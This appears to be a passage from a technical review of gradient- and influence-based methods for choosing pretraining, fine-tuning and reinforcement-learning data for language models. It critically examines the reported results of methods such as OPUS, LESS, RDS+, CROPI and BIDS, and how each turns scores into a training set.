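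A similar doubt is that the advantage of OPUS on GPT-2 Large with Muon may come mostly from a lucky choice of settings. *OPUS* tested seven combinations of buffer size, temperature and sketch length, and adopted the one with the best average on the same ten benchmarks. That combination scored 40.25, while the other six scored between 39.34 and 39.88. The mean of those six was 39.71, almost exactly the same as random data. The longest sketch, which should give the most accurate influence scores, produced the worst result.

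According to the paper's opening figure, OPUS reduces the computation needed to train GPT-2 XL on FineWeb eightfold compared with random selection. The figure doesn't compare OPUS with the quality classifiers, which did better than random selection in most settings. The main results don't support so large a saving. With AdamW, GPT-2 XL did better on 60 billion random tokens than on 30 billion chosen by OPUS, so the saving was less than twofold. With Muon, OPUS beat the longer random run, but not when the WSC benchmark is excluded. The abstract also says that OPUS outperformed training on 200 billion tokens, while the OPUS project page says the two were equal. The tables of benchmark results include no run of that length.

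These results also do not show how much the optimiser-aware score contributes. GREATS, which uses plain gradients, did worse than random data in three of the four settings. But GREATS also always takes the highest-scoring candidates, and doing the same in OPUS lowered OPUS's average for XL with Muon from 41.75 to 40.49. *OPUS* reports no test that removes only the optimiser's transformation.

### Better text and a larger model

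A second experiment used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier has rated for educational value. OPUS chose from pages rated 3, while the other methods used pages rated 4 or 5. For GPT-2 XL with Muon, OPUS averaged 44.99 and the best other method averaged 42.27. Much of the difference again comes from WSC, but OPUS still leads by about one point when WSC is excluded.

The lower-rated pages were hardly a handicap on these benchmarks, though *OPUS* presents them as one. Random selection averaged 41.81 on pages rated 3 and 41.92 on the better-rated ones. When OPUS chose from the better-rated pages, its average fell to 42.42, only 0.15 points above the best rival. With GPT-2 Large, OPUS instead scored slightly higher on the better-rated pages. Results that vary this much between pools and model sizes are hard to interpret without repeated runs.

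OPUS also continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters and is the largest model in these experiments, on a collection of science texts. With OPUS selecting the data, the model had better average scores on two sets of science tests after 0.5 billion tokens than it had with random selection after 3 billion. The paper describes this as a sixfold gain in data efficiency. However, the gain is sixfold only if the random run needed all 3 billion tokens to reach its final score, and it may have stopped improving long before then.

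### When the reference set comes from the benchmarks

OPUS builds its reference set from documents that resemble the ten benchmarks in its main evaluation. The benchmark questions only help choose which web pages serve as the target and never enter the training data, so this isn't training on the test. But they give OPUS information about the tests that a general quality classifier lacks. In the comparison, OPUS therefore benefits from both a better scoring method and a better-informed target.

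*OPUS* tested this target by replacing it with a standard reference set that was not matched to the benchmarks. For GPT-2 XL with Muon, the average score fell from 41.75 to 41.03, still above the 40.29 for random data. The benefit of matching again depends on WSC. Without that benchmark, the standard set scores 41.42 and the matched target 41.05. This suggests that OPUS doesn't need a target matched to the benchmarks.

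On six benchmarks outside the reference set, OPUS averaged 40.07, GREATS 39.42 and random data 38.09. Half of OPUS's gain over random data came from one test of logical inference between sentences. On several of the others, all the models scored close to chance. Every model did clearly better than chance on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. OPUS scored 67.1% on it and random data 66.4%.

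Predicting ordinary text is a broader test than answering multiple-choice questions. OPUS had the lowest average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on held-out pages from ten subject areas. For XL trained with Muon on FineWeb, the average was 3.26 with OPUS and 3.37 with random data, although values this low suggest that the paper is reporting the loss instead.

*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, October 2026) used the benchmarks more directly, with a reference set of questions and correct answers from five benchmarks. In tuning runs with a 124-million-parameter model and AdamW, selection lowered the loss on held-out answers from these benchmarks from 3.840 to 3.745, but raised the loss on held-out web text from 3.579 to 3.616. Updating the reference gradient more often increased both effects. OPUS may avoid the higher loss on web text because its reference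 examples are themselves web pages, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In a model with 720 million parameters, selection also improved accuracy on three of four benchmarks outside the reference set. It helped little on the fourth, which tests common sense. The benefits therefore extend beyond the target tasks, but they are less reliable there.

### Which optimisers benefit from selection

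Fan and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on 4.2 billion and 14 billion tokens, using five optimisers. At each step, they ran the model on a set of candidates and trained it on half of them. The table shows how much selection lowered the loss on held-out answers from the five target benchmarks, compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs.

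| Optimiser | 124M | 720M |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix (AdamW with a longer memory) | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia (scales steps by estimated curvature) | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion (uses only the sign of each update) | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

Their theory attributes these differences to how widely the scores spread. If all candidates have nearly the same score, choosing among them achieves little. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, training on the best candidates adds approximately

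c σ

to the expected fall in reference loss at each step. The number c depends only on the fraction kept. It is 0.80 for the best half and 1.27 for the best quarter.

With the Lion optimizer, almost all candidates get the same score. Lion adds the new gradient to a much larger running average and keeps only the sign of each entry, and a single candidate rarely changes any signs. AdamW makes candidates easier to tell apart because it amplifies gradients for parameters that most text hardly affects. Muon discards some differences between candidates because it evens out the strength of the update.

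The theory fits AdamW and Lion well but not Sophia. Sophia should also have a wide spread of scores, yet it gained less than a quarter as much as AdamW. A wide spread helps only if the scores are also accurate. Fan and colleagues checked in 15 runs that the chosen candidates' scores exceeded the average by about cσ. This confirms that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, but not that they predict the actual fall in loss.

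### Why AdamW scoring works under Muon

OPUS assumes that the best score is the one that matches the optimiser in use. Fan and colleagues tested this by training with one optimiser and scoring with the transformation of another. When they trained with AdamW, AdamW scoring gave the best results, and scores based on Sophia or Lion were barely better than no selection. When they trained with Muon, AdamW scoring was again the best by a clear margin, and even plain gradient similarity beat Muon's own scoring.

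A possible explanation is that Muon's transformation describes the actual update more accurately, but AdamW's is better at separating useful candidates from useless ones. A score needs to do both, which would explain why an optimiser that trains a model very well can still be a poor basis for choosing its data.

Another, simpler explanation is that the Muon scores were inaccurate. Applying the exact transformation to each candidate takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues used a less demanding substitute that behaves differently from the version in their theory. OPUS uses a different approximation, so the experiment doesn't directly show that OPUS would do better with AdamW scores. It does show that matching the scores to the optimiser doesn't guarantee better selection, and that AdamW scoring is a sensible default.

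### Whether selection repays its computation

Reading more candidates allows stricter selection but takes more computation. Under the same bell-curve assumption, Fan and colleagues show that the gain from selection per token read is greatest when the model reads exactly twice as much as it trains on. Reading four times as much makes the gain per step 59% larger than reading twice as much, but the gain per token read 20% smaller. In their experiments at 124 million parameters, the gain per token read also peaked when the model read twice as much as it trained on.

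Even at the best ratio, which is two, selecting data may be worse than not selecting. Suppose an ordinary step lowers the reference loss by μ on average. Choosing the better half of the candidates raises this to μ + 0.8σ. If scoring a candidate takes as much computation as training on it, two ordinary steps would take the same computation and lower the loss by about 2μ. Selection is then better only if σ is more than 1.25 times μ.

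OptiSelect runs the full forward and backward pass on every candidate. When Fan and colleagues gave ordinary training as many tokens as the selection runs had read, ordinary training achieved lower loss and higher accuracy with all five optimisers, though the gap was smaller for the larger model. Selection therefore reduced the number of tokens the model had to train on, but not the total computation.

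If scoring added only the 4.7% overhead that *OPUS* reports, and the scores were just as accurate, the same calculation would require σ to be only about 0.06 times μ. Much of that low overhead comes from scoring only 512 tokens per sequence, and neither study measures how much accuracy the scores lose when they cover so little of the text.

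## Choosing fine-tuning data for a target skill

Choosing data for fine-tuning avoids several of the difficulties of choosing it for pretraining. A trained model already exists, so a developer can take gradients from the same model that will be fine-tuned. The pool is smaller, typically between 100,000 and a few million instructions with answers, whereas DsDm scored 217 million slices of web text. The developer also often knows which skill the model should gain and can use a few examples of that skill as the reference set.

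### How LESS works

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, developed a method for this setting that later studies often use as a baseline. It adapts TracIn's gradient similarity to fine-tuning in six steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for four passes over a random 5% of the pool, and save a checkpoint after each pass. This warm-up trains only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the network while its original weights stay fixed. In Llama 2 7B the adapters have 135 million parameters, less than 2% of the model.
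2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient for the adapters and convert it into the update that Adam, the optimiser behind AdamW, would make.
3. Shrink each update to 8,192 numbers by random projection, and store the result.
4. Compute and project the gradients of the reference examples, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
5. Score each candidate by the cosine similarity between its update and each subtask's average gradient.
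6. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, and fine-tune on the top 5% of the pool.

The score of candidate z for a reference example q is

score(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(q, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

where θᵢ is the checkpoint after pass i, ηᵢ is the average learning rate in that pass, and Γ is the Adam update. The cosine is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1.

LESS takes the later checkpoints and Adam's running averages from a short warm-up run on random data, because both depend on training data the developer has not chosen yet. Without the warm-up, data chosen for Llama 2 7B gave an average of 46.2 on three tests, barely above the 46.0 for random data and well below the 49.3 for the full method. That version also lacked the Adam correction, but the correction seems to matter less than the warm-up. When the warm-up covered the whole pool, the average was 50.5 with the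 correction and 49.7 with plain gradients.

### Why short answers score too highly

LESS uses the cosine because the plain dot product strongly favours short answers. An example's gradient is the average of the gradients on each token of its answer. Token gradients point in many directions, so they partly cancel in a long answer and leave a smaller average than in a short one.

Suppose each token's gradient is a shared signal of length 1 plus independent noise of squared length 99, and an answer's gradient is the average over its tokens. A one-token answer then has a gradient of length √(1 + 99) = 10, and a 100-token answer has one of length √(1 + 0.99) ≈ 1.4. If the reference gradient has length 1, and its cosine is 0.1 with the short answer's gradient and 0.5 with the long one's, the dot products are 1.0 and 0.7. The short answer scores higher even though its gradient is much less aligned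 with the reference. Xia and colleagues use a similar model to explain the pattern, but doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens of a text are related.

The effect on selection was large. The table shows the average length in tokens of the chosen answers, with the resulting test score in brackets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, TyDiQA of questions about passages in several languages, and BBH of hard reasoning tasks.

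| Target | Random data | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 105 (46.5) | 11 (47.3) | 15 (50.2) |
| TyDiQA | 105 (52.7) | 20 (52.3) | 44 (56.2) |
| BBH | 105 (38.9) | 19 (37.4) | 101 (41.5) |

LESS did slightly worse than random selection on average when it used the dot product. With cosine similarity, it still selected short answers for MMLU, where the right answer is a single letter, but it selected long ones for BBH, whose reference examples include written-out reasoning. DsDm could not have had the same problem, because all its slices were the same length.

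### What LESS achieved

The original experiments used a pool of about 270,000 examples from four public instruction datasets. Each target had between 9 and 285 reference examples. The table shows average scores over the three tests.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.5 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
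| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 57.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine, three of them with Mistral 7B. On MMLU, however, the two stronger models did better with no fine-tuning, so LESS only lowered their scores by less than random selection did.

Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and storing them took 17.7 GB. A developer can then choose data for another skill in under a minute, because only the reference gradients are new.

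LESS often chose examples that resembled the target in more than surface features. For a Bengali reading-comprehension question, keyword search and a method based on the model's internal representations both returned Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS returned an English example that asked a question about a passage. It also drew mainly on one dataset for each target.

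### A simpler method on larger pools

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results hold for the much larger data pools that developers use. They gathered 5.8 million examples from the sources of TÜLU 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model, and compared nine selection methods on seven tasks. RDS+, which uses no gradients, performed best.

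RDS+ runs the model forward over each example and takes the vector that the last layer produces for each token. It averages these vectors with weights proportional to position, so in a text of four tokens the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count more because their vectors draw on more of the text. RDS+ then compares each candidate's average with each reference example's by cosine similarity, and takes the closest remaining candidate for each reference example in turn until the training set is full.

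In the main comparison, each method chose 10,000 examples per task for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Nearly four-fifths of the average gap between LESS and RDS+ comes from one programming test with 148 problems, on which LESS scored 19.6, RDS+ 31.8 and balanced random selection 27.9. Over the other six tasks, RDS+ led by an average of only about half a point, and LESS was better at mathematics and clearly better on TyDiQA. Each of these scores for LESS and RDS+ comes from a single run.

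The amount of compute LESS needs is a stronger argument against it. Ivison and colleagues' formulas imply that choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 with LESS takes 30 times as much compute as training on them afterwards, while RDS+ takes about 7 times as much. LESS would take 870 times as much for the full pool, so they did not run it. RDS+ gained 4 points from the larger pool, while several methods that need little compute, including some based on how well the model predicts the text, got worse.

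RDS+ also worked for choosing a single training set for all seven tasks. With 326,000 examples from the full pool, it averaged 50.9, against 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the human-curated TÜLU 2 mixture. This was about as good as training on the whole pool. However, its extra compute was worthwhile compared with random selection only for training sets of roughly this size or larger.

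These results reverse those of Xia and colleagues, who had found an earlier version of RDS worse than random selection. That version used only the last token's vector, but this explains little of the reversal, because RDS still averaged 45.4, ahead of LESS, when Ivison and colleagues used only the last token. The two studies also differed in their data pools, how they combined scores across reference examples, and whether they trained the whole model or only adapters. Neither study shows which of these differences caused the reversal.

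RDS+ has since become a baseline. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports gains of 1.4 and 1.5 points over it when choosing 70,000 and 100,000 examples from a pool of 2 million. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) describes another method that takes little compute. It keeps every instruction and selects the answer to which the target model assigns the highest probability.

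### Spreading scores from a few landmarks

One way to reduce the compute that gradient methods need is to calculate gradients for only a small share of the examples. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) calculates them for 4,096 randomly chosen examples, called "landmarks", from a pool of 200,000 (about 2%).

Influence Distillation first gives every example a fingerprint that takes little compute to produce. The fingerprint records how the output of the model's first four blocks of layers would change if their parameters moved in a random direction. The method then writes each fingerprint as a weighted sum of landmark fingerprints and applies the same weights to the landmarks' influence scores. If an example's fingerprint is 0.7 times one landmark's plus 0.3 times another's, and these landmarks score 2 and −1, the example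 scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. This assumes that the examples' gradients are related to one another in the same way as their fingerprints. Nikdan and colleagues designed the fingerprints for this purpose after finding that existing embeddings correlated only weakly with gradients.

For each of six tasks, 10,000 examples were chosen, and the results were averaged over three runs. The table shows the average gain over random selection.

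| Model | RDS+ | Influence Distillation | Selection compute relative to RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.85 | +2.30 | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.65 | +0.77 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +4.28 | +6.52 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.28 | +0.18 | 28% |

Influence Distillation has a higher average than random selection for three of the four models, but its largest gain, 6.5 points with Qwen2.5 1.5B, is misleading because almost all of it comes from SQuAD. Influence Distillation scored 54.4 on SQuAD, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, while random selection scored only 16.5. Without SQuAD, the gain is 0.2 points. For the two Llama models, the methods differ by less than a point, and each method leads on one model.

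The compute figures also leave out a warm-up on 10,000 random examples. For Llama 2 7B, the published totals are 872 units for Influence Distillation and 2,800 for RDS+. Counted the same way, one pass of warm-up training would add about 420 units, so RDS+ would use 2.2 times as much compute as Influence Distillation rather than 3.2 times. The warm-up can stay the same size as the pool grows, so it matters less for larger pools.

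### Scoring with forward passes only

Memory can be as much of an obstacle as computation. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, while a forward pass can discard them as it goes. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates the whole influence function from forward passes.

The method nudges the parameters in 30 random directions and uses the changes in reference loss to estimate the reference gradient. It uses similar estimates to find the direction Δ = H⁻¹∇L(q, θ). It then needs only two losses for each candidate:

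score(z) ≈ [L(z, θ + αΔ) − L(z, θ)] / α

where α is a small number. A step along Δ raises the reference loss, so a candidate whose loss also rises has a gradient that pulls the model in a useful direction. In the three-point example from earlier, θ is 3 and Δ is 1. With α = 0.01, the loss on the point 1 rises from 2 to 2.02005, giving a score of 2.005, and the loss on the point 6 falls from 4.5 to 4.47005, giving −2.995. The exact scores were 2 and −3.

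He et al. chose 10,000 examples from 200,000 to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model. The best of four versions of ZOIF averaged 51.97 on MMLU, BBH and SQuAD, compared with 51.68 for LESS and 49.70 for random selection. The lead over LESS is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain over random selection again came from SQuAD, and the model scored lower on MMLU with the chosen data than with random data. A version of ZOIF that ignored curvature averaged 51.71, so estimating curvature added little here. The comparison does not include RDS+.

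For this model, ZOIF used at most 1.9 GB of memory and took about 35 hours, compared with 3.1 GB and about 40 hours for the same calculation with backward passes. For Llama 2 7B, memory use fell from about 16 GB to 13 GB and the time hardly changed. ZOIF is therefore useful mainly when memory is limited. It does not make selection much faster, because it still runs the full model twice on every candidate.

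### Teaching an encoder to predict gradient rankings

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, June 2026) avoids running the full model on most of the pool. Like MATES, it trains a small network to predict influence from text. It first computes LoRA gradients for a sample of candidates and reference examples, and records the cosine similarity of every pair. It then trains an encoder, a network that turns text into an embedding, so that the similarity between two examples' embeddings matches the similarity between their gradients. The smallest encoder has 68 million parameters. Because the encoder also embeds the reference examples, it can score the same pool against new ones without retraining, provided the new examples resemble its training data.

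In the main test, the encoder learned to predict rankings from Qwen3-4B, with instruction examples as candidates and BBH as the target. It scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra, an efficient gradient method, running on Qwen3-4B. It was also 18 times as fast as LoGra running on a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model, and its rankings were more accurate. Including training time, the encoder became faster overall than LoGra on the smaller model after about 25,000 examples, far fewer than a typical pool contains.

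A separate test measured how well methods could find 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 conversations, with Pythia-1B as the target model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Influcoder scored 0.646, LESS scored 0.659, and the encoder before training scored 0.544. Influcoder took 126 seconds plus 247 for setup, and LESS took 4,801 seconds, so Influcoder was about 13 times as fast even with setup included.

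Kachler and colleagues did not train any model on data that Influcoder selected, so its gain over random selection is unknown. Predicting gradient rankings more accurately may not lead to better data selection. RDS+ predicted them worse than every gradient method in their study, yet it chose better training data than LESS in Ivison and colleagues' comparison. Influcoder's accuracy also drops sharply on kinds of data that its encoder did not see in training, so a developer would need to sample the pool broadly before relying on it.

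### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

All these methods assume that each example comes with an answer to learn from. Many developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. A problem's gradient therefore depends on the solutions the current model writes, and writing them takes time. In one setting with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating solutions for a batch took 320 seconds, while the forward and backward pass took 36 seconds.

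Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, avoid generating new solutions for scoring. Before training, they collect K solutions to every problem from the original model, and they reuse these throughout. The estimated gradient for a problem is

g ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Aₖ × (average over the tokens of solution k of ∇ρ)

Here ρ is the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability that the original model gave it, so its gradient reflects how the model has changed. Aₖ measures how much better a solution did than the others, and equals its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one solution in four is right, it has A = 1.73 and each wrong one has A = −0.58. This estimate is "off-policy", meaning that the solutions come from an earlier model, and it is reasonable only while the two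 models remain similar. The training objective helps keep them similar by penalising large departures from the original.

If the original model solved a problem every time or never, all the problem's A values are zero, so it has no gradient. Removing such problems left Zhu and colleagues with only about 19,000 of 47,000 to score for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some of the removed problems that were too hard for the original model might have become useful later in training, but the method cannot identify them without new solutions.

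Their full method, CROPI, scores the remaining problems by the cosine similarity of their gradients to those of up to 100 reference problems. It uses cosine similarity partly to remove the effect of solution length. CROPI trains the model on the top 10% of the pool for a stage, then scores the problems again with the updated model. In a test with 50 problems, random projection of the full gradients preserved only 13% of each gradient's nearest neighbours, about what chance would give. Keeping a random tenth of the entries before projecting raised this to nearly 80%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the projection had been amplifying rounding errors.

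After 1,000 training steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 70.3% on the two target tests with CROPI and 69.4% with the whole pool. Choosing data by influence only once gave 68.7%, which suggests that repeated scoring helps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CROPI led by 1.2 points on the target tests after 600 steps. These gains in final accuracy are small, and the reference problems came from the same benchmarks as the test problems.

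The larger benefit is speed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy as with the whole pool in 2.66 times fewer steps, and in about 2.2 times less time including scoring. The scoring time covers the gradient calculations but not the initial collection of solutions, a step that Zhu and colleagues consider necessary for any selection method of this kind. A developer who does not already have those solutions would save less time.

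## Turning scores into a training set

Most of the methods so far score each document separately and keep the ones with the best scores. This works well if their effects add up, but often they don't. Two documents that cover the same material help the model less together than you'd expect from their scores, and two that complement each other help it more. The joint effect of a set of examples, called group influence, can differ from the sum of their separate effects in size and even in sign.

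### Why separate effects do not add up

In the three-point example, the training points 1, 2 and 6 have scores of +2, +1 and −3 for the query 2. With a budget of two points, choosing the top scorers gives the best pair, 1 and 2. With a budget of one, it would select 1, although the best single point is 2.

Point 1 is useful only because it offsets point 6. With all three points, the mean is 3, and point 1 pulls it down towards the query. Without point 6, the mean is 1.5, and point 1 pulls it away from the query. Point 1's score at that mean is −0.25, and removing the point lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.

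More accurate scores would not solve this problem. Retraining without the point 1 raises the loss by 1.5, and retraining without the point 6 lowers it by 0.375. These exact effects add up to a predicted increase of 1.125 for removing both points, but removing both leaves only the point 2 and lowers the loss by 0.5.

For language models, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, locate the interaction in the formula for how later training wears away an example's effect. They write the product of the later steps' factors as I + R, which splits the effect of an example z on a query q into two terms:

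η ∇L(q)ᵀ ∇L(z) + η ∇L(q)ᵀ R ∇L(z)

The left-hand term is gradient similarity, and the term with R accounts for all the effects of later batches on the push from z. In the one-parameter model, about 12% of the push remains after 20 more steps, so gradient similarity alone would overstate the remaining effect by a factor of about eight. The split is imperfect because the models used to compute both gradients also depend on the rest of the training data.

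### A selection that collapsed onto one source

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) report a clear failure of top-k selection in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*. Their pool held 5,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set and 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly dataset. They scored the pool with LESS, using GSM8K as the target, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. All 1,000 were mathematics problems, mostly between 30 and 66 words long.

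They also tried quotas, which fix how many examples come from each source and length range. Their own method, Cached Diverse Influence Selection (CDIS), combines quotas with partly outdated gradients to save computation. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test for three random samples of the pool.

| Selection | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 19.6 | 23.7 | 35.6 | 26.3 |
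| Random | 52.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| CDIS | 61.6 | 47.7 | 43.8 | 51.0 |
| Quotas, fresh gradients | 66.1 | 45.3 | 54.4 | 55.3 |

On average, top-k selection was 13 points worse than random selection, and CDIS was 12 points better. Nearly all of the top-k deficit comes from the first pool, and on the third pool top-k matched random selection. The advantage of quotas is more consistent, since both quota versions beat random selection on every pool. That advantage is also large compared with training noise, since retraining on an identical selection with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of about 4 points.

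Random selection from this pool already gives roughly equal numbers of examples from each source and a wide range of lengths. Quotas with fresh gradients beat random selection by 16 points, so that lead comes mostly from using the scores to choose examples within each group. The scores were useful for comparing mathematics problems with each other but misleading for deciding how much mathematics to include.

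It is less clear why training only on mathematics would lower a model's score on a mathematics test. Su and colleagues blame the loss of variety in source and length. But all the trained models scored below the published results for the original model, which they attribute partly to the training data's chat format and to strict marking of short answers. Some of the differences in score may therefore reflect how the models present their answers rather than how well they reason.

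### Setting the quotas

The quotas in this experiment divide the budget equally. With k examples to choose, C sources and B length ranges per source, each group gets

k / (C × B) = 1,000 / (2 × 4) = 125 examples

and the highest-scoring candidates in each group fill its places. Both kinds of quota seem to matter. On 200 GSM8K questions, with the first pool, length quotas alone still selected only mathematics and gave 10% accuracy. Source quotas alone gave 41%, and the two together gave 65.5%.

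The result also depends heavily on the split. Accuracy fell to 40% when the share of mathematics rose from 50% to 70%, and to 35% when the share rose to 80%. The influence scores did not show that an equal split was best, so a developer with a dozen sources would have to find good proportions some other way.

Many datasets have no source labels. Clustering can replace them by grouping examples whose gradients are similar and giving each cluster places in proportion to its size:

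k_c = k × N_c / N

where N_c is the number of candidates in cluster c and N is the size of the pool. Su and colleagues used k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest of a set number of centres. Eight clusters separated mathematics from general instructions almost perfectly, and the quotas produced 517 of one and 483 of the other. With fresh gradients, the resulting model scored 57.9% on the first pool, above random selection but well below the 66.1% from labelled quotas. With the partly outdated gradients of CDIS it scored 46.8%, below random. Two such different sources are also unusually easy to separate.

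### Reusing old gradients

CDIS is also meant to avoid recomputing every candidate's gradient whenever the model changes. Su and colleagues saved gradients at step 80 of a 132-step warm-up and combined them with new reference gradients at step 120. Across seven settings, the rank correlation between these scores and fully updated ones was 0.95 to 0.99, but the top 1,000 missed 10 to 22% of the examples that full recomputation would have chosen. The correlation over the whole pool can be high even when many examples near the cut-off change rank, and only those changes affect selection.

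CDIS therefore recomputes gradients only for the candidates most likely to be near or above the cut-off:

1. Score every candidate with its old gradient and the new reference gradient.
2. Recompute the gradients of the top 30%.
3. Fit a straight line, new score ≈ a × old score + b, to the recomputed candidates, and use it to adjust all the other scores.
4. Fill the quotas from the combined list.

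For plain top-k selection of a tenth of the pool, refreshing the top 30% recovered the same examples as full recomputation in all seven settings, while refreshing a random 30% recovered about 90% of them. With quotas, CDIS recovered only 77 to 94%, because the top 30% came mostly from the source closest to the target, so the other source was left mostly with old gradients. Refreshing the top 30% within each group raised this to 92 to 100%. Su and colleagues did not train models on the selections from this per-group refresh, so the 4-point gap between CDIS and full recomputation might be avoidable.

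After the first selection, which must compute every gradient, each selection took 20 minutes instead of 67. Old gradients were less reliable when they came from very early in the warm-up. Without a refresh, gradients from step 40 recovered only 57 to 77% of the top 1,000 at step 120.

These rankings changed far less than those in MATES, where predictors frozen at one checkpoint soon had correlations below 0.5 with fresh probes. The two results are compatible because a short fine-tuning run that trains only small adapters changes a model much less than tens of thousands of pretraining steps do, and because the MATES figure also includes the predictors' own errors.

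### When some tasks get higher scores than others

Scores can also favour one target skill over another. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used LESS to choose data for seven tests at once, covering coding, mathematics, logic, knowledge and following instructions, with the same number of reference examples for each test. Llama 3 8B averaged 44.4 when trained on the tenth of the pool that LESS chose, compared with 44.9 for random selection.

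The pool consisted of reasoning problems, but its highest average influence was on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mainly test knowledge. LESS scores each candidate by its highest influence on any task, so it chose more examples for MMLU than for any other test. These examples did not help. The model scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 when trained on random data.

Answer length may be part of the cause. Across six of the seven tests, average influence was higher when the reference answers were shorter, and MMLU answers are the shortest. Cosine similarity removes the effect of short answers' larger gradient magnitude, but averaging over fewer tokens may also affect the gradients' direction. The pattern did not hold among examples within a test, so length does not fully explain the result.

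Dai and colleagues correct the scales with a method called BIDS. If A_ij is the influence of candidate i on reference example j, they replace it with

(A_ij − μ_j) / σ_j

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of all candidates' scores for that reference example. A score of 2 then means two standard deviations above average, whichever task the reference example comes from.

BIDS then builds the training set one example at a time. At each step it adds the candidate with the largest value of

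max over j of (A_ij − average of A_kj over the examples k already chosen)

Suppose three candidates have normalised scores for mathematics and coding of (2, 0), (1.9, 0) and (0, 1.5), and two are to be selected. Ranking them by their highest score would select the two mathematics examples. BIDS also starts with (2, 0), but this brings the set's mathematics average to 2, which the second mathematics example doesn't exceed. The coding example exceeds the set's coding average by 1.5, so BIDS selects it next.

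| Average over seven tests, Llama 3 8B | 5% of the pool | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LESS | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| BIDS without one-at-a-time selection | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

The gains over random selection are about 1 point for the smaller sets and 0.4 for the largest. They are also less balanced than the method was designed to make them. At 10%, about two-thirds of the gain comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and at 15% the combined results on the other six tests were slightly worse. With Mistral 7B, BIDS beat random selection by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

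The sets that BIDS chose had lower average influence on most tasks than sets of the highest-scoring examples, yet they produced better models. Dai and colleagues see this as evidence that the effects of high-scoring examples are not additive.

### Drawing at random with a temperature

MATES selects documents by Gumbel-top-k selection, which adds randomness instead of setting quotas. It gives each document i with score s_i the key

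s_i / τ + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

and keeps the k documents with the largest keys. Here u_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature. This is equivalent to drawing documents one at a time without replacement, each with a probability proportional to exp(s_i / τ). A temperature near zero gives ordinary top-k selection, and a very high one gives random selection. The table applies the rule to the three-point example, with the developer keeping one point.

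| Temperature | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 6 | Expected query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 1.57 |

A little randomness helps here because the scores rank the two good points in the wrong order. Too much randomness lets in the point 6, which is far worse than either. The best temperature depends on how reliable the scores are and how spread out they are, so a developer has to find it by experiment.

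Gumbel-top-k selection makes the training set more varied, but it doesn't measure overlap between documents. Two copies of a document have the same chance of selection, and drawing one doesn't make the other less likely to be drawn. Random drawing also can't correct scores that systematically favour one task. Dai and colleagues tried a form of temperature-based sampling, and it did worse than LESS's own rule in five of six comparisons.

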